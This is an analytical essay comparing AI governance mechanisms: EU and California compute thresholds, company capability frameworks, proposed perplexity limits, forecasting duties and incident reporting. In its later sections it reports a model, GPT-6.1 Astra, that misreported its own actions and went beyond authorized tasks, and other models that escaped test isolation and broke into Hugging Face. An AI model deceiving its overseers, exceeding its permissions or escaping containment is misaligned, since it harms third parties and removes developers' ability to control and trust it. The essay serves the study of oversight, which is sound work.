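The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model has the abilities that put it in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 27, 2026). According to *GPAI models*, an unofficial copy of the relevant articles, developers must test these models (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

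California's threshold is ten times as high. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, about three months after the governor signed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

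Every developer above California's threshold must publish basic information about a new model by the time of its release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't ban any model or set a minimum standard of safety. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million cutoff.

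A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross either compute threshold from its planned size and amount of training data, without predicting a benchmark score. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a model would reach the EU's threshold at about 290 billion parameters and California's at about 910 billion. California's law applies as soon as a developer starts training a model that it intends to train with enough compute to cross the state's threshold.

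Compute thresholds therefore work well when a new model is more capable than expected because it is larger than expected. They also work when a model above the threshold is unexpectedly capable for any other reason, since its developer has the same duties however capable it is. The danger is that a model below the threshold will be more capable than expected.

### Better models with the same compute

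Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU with about the same training compute, only about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. The largest Minerva model's technical training used about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold. Leaving out Chinchilla would not be a flaw in the law, because Chinchilla was much weaker than today's models. But similar gains could make a future model below the threshold as capable as models that are now above it.

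Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, three times the EU's threshold, an equally capable model would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, a ninth of the threshold.

Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, such as Minerva's repeated attempts at each problem. If written-out reasoning improves performance as much as a ninefold increase in training compute, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated for many benchmarks, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that uses it could match one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that doesn't.

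The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk group if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the group, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also use evidence about what the model can do to argue that it is harmless (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is too weak (Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

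California's law has no such exceptions, because it defines frontier models by compute alone. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then have to pass another law.

### Should the thresholds rise or fall?

The Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new act of parliament. Whether the figure should rise or fall depends on its aim. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim is to single out the most advanced models, which then cost at least tens of millions of euros to train. For that purpose the threshold should rise as training budgets grow, but it should fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of ability.

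The two aims soon require very different thresholds. If budgets triple each year and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years the threshold would be 9 × 10²⁵ under the first aim and 1.1 × 10²⁴ under the second, which is 81 times lower.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI app, had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold. It was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. The EU may have kept it there deliberately, but policymakers won't necessarily change a figure just because they have the power to do so quickly.

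Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria favor compute over test results, which aren't available until the model has been trained.

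Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that "systemic risk" in the EU's law is more a stand-in for not knowing what models can do than a concrete threshold. This vagueness makes it hard for developers to know their duties in advance, but it also lets the Commission respond to a surprisingly capable small model without waiting for a new law, provided that someone notices the model.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

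A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published frameworks built around these thresholds. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

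The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level.

| Company | When it tests or reports | Margin for further progress |
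|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one | No fixed number since October 2024 |
| Google | Full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is better enough to undermine the safety case | Alert levels below the critical ones, which Google can adjust if progress speeds up |
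| OpenAI | Automated tests frequent enough to keep up with model updates, plus deeper reviews by experts | In August 2026, tightened controls when it could not rule out the Critical level |

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI relies on automated tests because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. A test schedule based only on major training runs would therefore miss some improvements.

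These frameworks work well when a test result is surprising, because once a test has found an ability, it doesn't matter whether the model gained it through size, data or a new training method. They work badly if a model crosses a threshold between tests, or if the tests don't show what the model can do.

Anthropic has had both difficulties. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold margin in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy updates that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish that margin, because it could not confidently predict with its methods how abilities would change with scale. It replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement for informal estimates.

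That correction was reasonable because a test of one dangerous ability is more like a single task than a whole benchmark. In Owen's backtest, single tasks were much harder to predict, so a precise sixfold margin would have given false assurance.

Anthropic also found that it had run some of its tests without letting the model write out its reasoning or without giving it repeated attempts. It thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. But both techniques helped raise Minerva's score far above the forecasts, so leaving them out of a safety test could hide a large gain.

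### How much warning do the tests give?

In 2024, Anthropic changed its schedule to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements made after the main training. Assessments tied to effective compute come sooner when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold and quadruples in 7.6 months. If that pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in 3.8 months.

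Anthropic's current reports are mostly scheduled by date instead. The exceptions for significantly more capable or riskier models could lead to an earlier analysis, but only after Anthropic itself decides that a model qualifies.

Google's alert levels are meant to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google doesn't publish a numerical margin, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a score of 80% on some test marks the critical level and scores usually rise by 1 in log-odds between assessments. An alert at 60% is then just low enough, because a model that scores 59% now should score slightly under 80% next time. If progress is twice as fast, the same model will score 91%. To allow for a jump as large as Minerva's on MATH, the alert would have to be at 23%, which would probably produce many false alarms.

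Some thresholds are hard to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up used a different baseline and was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled. In February, Anthropic had already found it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 met an earlier version of this threshold. Despite this uncertainty, it published a report on the risk of sabotage, which was a sensible response.

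Also, not every company has committed to stop when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are not hard commitments either.

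Google has loosened its position too. In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to pause development or release, or add further precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. The current version lets Google consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already public. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

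Anthropic's argument about careless rivals has some merit, since a pause by one company may not reduce the total risk much. But acting on it weakens the rules after a sudden advance, when they matter most, because such an advance is likely to intensify competition.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the public doesn't know which ones.

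OpenAI could act on these results without having forecast them. The setback was also limited, since the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow down releases.

OpenAI delayed the model because of how it behaved, so the decision isn't a pure example of a capability threshold, though behavior and capability are related. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

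A clearer example of a capability threshold came in August, when OpenAI's upcoming model Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI, without waiting for a final finding, restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused work that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI compared this to its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology.

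About three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here's why it matters* reports that OpenAI still planned to release the model, with limited access to its cyber abilities. Because the company had treated "we can't rule it out" as a trigger, it had extra protection during those three weeks.

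But a test before release can come too late. In July, other OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this incident and the early results for Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

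The GPT-6.1 decision is also only moderate evidence that voluntary thresholds work. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the results. It was under heavy pressure after the summer's incidents, and AI executives were due to meet the US president the next day. A company under less public scrutiny might have chosen differently.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how capable models can become before developers must prove that their safeguards are adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base these limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and equals e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

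A limit on perplexity would combine some advantages of the other two approaches. Developers can predict loss well before training a large model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could often tell in advance that a model would pass the limit. Perplexity also reflects more efficient training, which a compute threshold does not. The refitted loss formula gives a perplexity of 7.39 for Gopher and 7.20 for Chinchilla, although they used about the same compute.

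But perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. It also misses gains from majority voting, which doesn't change the model. Pachocki also admits that labs' figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### The EU Code's duty to forecast

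The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. It asks each signatory to define tiers of risk and to estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and they can draw on surveys and joint forecasts.

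It makes sense to ask developers when their models will reach the next tier, because they know their own plans and have results from smaller models trained in the same way. But if they forecast three years and a model gets there in one, safeguards planned for the third year will be late.

The estimates would be more useful if regulators scored them. For a range of dates, this is possible only if the developer states how likely the range is to contain the right one. Gneiting and Raftery describe a suitable rule, the interval score. For an 80% range it is

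score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it,

and lower is better. Suppose one developer expects to reach the next tier in 12 to 30 months and another in 6 to 36 months.

| Tier reached after | Score for 12 to 30 months | Score for 6 to 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 18 | 30 |
| 8 months | 58 | 30 |
| 3 months | 108 | 60 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one if the result falls inside it, and much worse if the result falls outside. So a developer can't get a good score by giving a range too wide to help with planning, or by claiming more certainty than it has.

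These estimates would be difficult to score fairly, because a developer influences both when it trains a model and how it judges the result. A developer that predicted too late a date could make its forecast look accurate by delaying its tests. Models also reach new tiers too rarely to show whether a developer's errors come from bias or bad luck.

Regulators could reduce both problems by also asking developers to forecast scores on tests run by outsiders. If a well-calibrated developer made 20 independent forecasts, five or more results would exceed its 90th percentile only about 4% of the time, so seeing that many would suggest its forecasts were too low. Real results would not be independent, so regulators would need several years of them.

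A record of errors would still help with planning. If new tiers had typically arrived in 60% of the time a developer predicted, a regulator told to expect one in 24 months could prepare for it to arrive in about 14. Developers might object to revealing their plans to competitors, but a regulator could keep the forecasts confidential and publish the scores later.

### Learning faster from reports and reviews

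Governments also need to know what has already happened inside companies, which may use a model for months before releasing it. Under SB 53, large developers must normally report to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

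The table shows how much models' 50% time horizon would grow during each of these delays if progress followed METR's original trend or its recent one.

| Interval | Where it applies | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's incident reports | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | Anthropic's deadline for analyzing a significantly riskier internal model | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
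| 3 months | California's summaries on internal use | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Longest gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | California's review of its definitions | 3.6 times | 10 times |

Yearly reviews that kept up reasonably well with the original trend could therefore fall far behind the recent one. Legislators could instead require a review whenever an agreed measure, such as the time horizon, doubles. The frequency of reviews would then rise and fall with the pace of progress.

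Incident reports arrive faster, but California's definition leaves out many near misses. An incident must usually involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met this definition, even though it revealed a serious failure of containment. A broader definition would give governments earlier warning but also produce more reports about minor faults.

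Reports on AI's role in research could reveal a change in the pace of AI progress before it shows in public models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on matters such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert oversight. They warn that benchmarks alone may not show how far companies have automated research, and that institutions may not adapt as fast as AI improves. Combined industry-wide figures would protect trade secrets but could hide a sudden advance at one company.

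Confidentiality also limits how much outside forecasters can learn. California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records law, and developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year. It also forbids developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for warning the authorities directly, which helps when a company's reports are incomplete.

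### The rules compared

These rules fail in different circumstances, so they work better together. A compute threshold can determine which developers must test their models, and the test results can determine which safeguards those models need. California's law already works roughly this way for large developers, which must follow the capability thresholds in their published frameworks. Its main weakness is that the developers write those thresholds themselves.

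| Rule | Trigger | Information needed | Failure if progress is faster than expected | Failure if progress is slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Planned or actual training compute | Model size and amount of training | Misses capable models below the threshold | Burdens developers of models that pose little risk |
| Capability threshold | Test results | Tests that bring out everything a model can do | Model crosses the threshold between tests or before safeguards are ready | Unnecessary testing |
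| Perplexity limit (proposed) | How well a model predicts text | Comparable figures from every developer | Misses gains from reasoning and repeated attempts | Unnecessary measurement |
| Duty to forecast | Updates to a developer's safety framework | Developer's plans and results from smaller models | Safeguards arrive late | Safeguards arrive earlier than needed |
| Disclosure | A release, or every three months | Developer's own risk assessments | Government learns of a new ability months late | Unnecessary paperwork |
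| Incident reporting | An event that meets the legal definition | Developer notices the event and classifies it correctly | Harm comes before the first report | Few reports to learn from |
| Scheduled review | A date | Recent evidence about models | Definitions go out of date between reviews | Reviews that change nothing |
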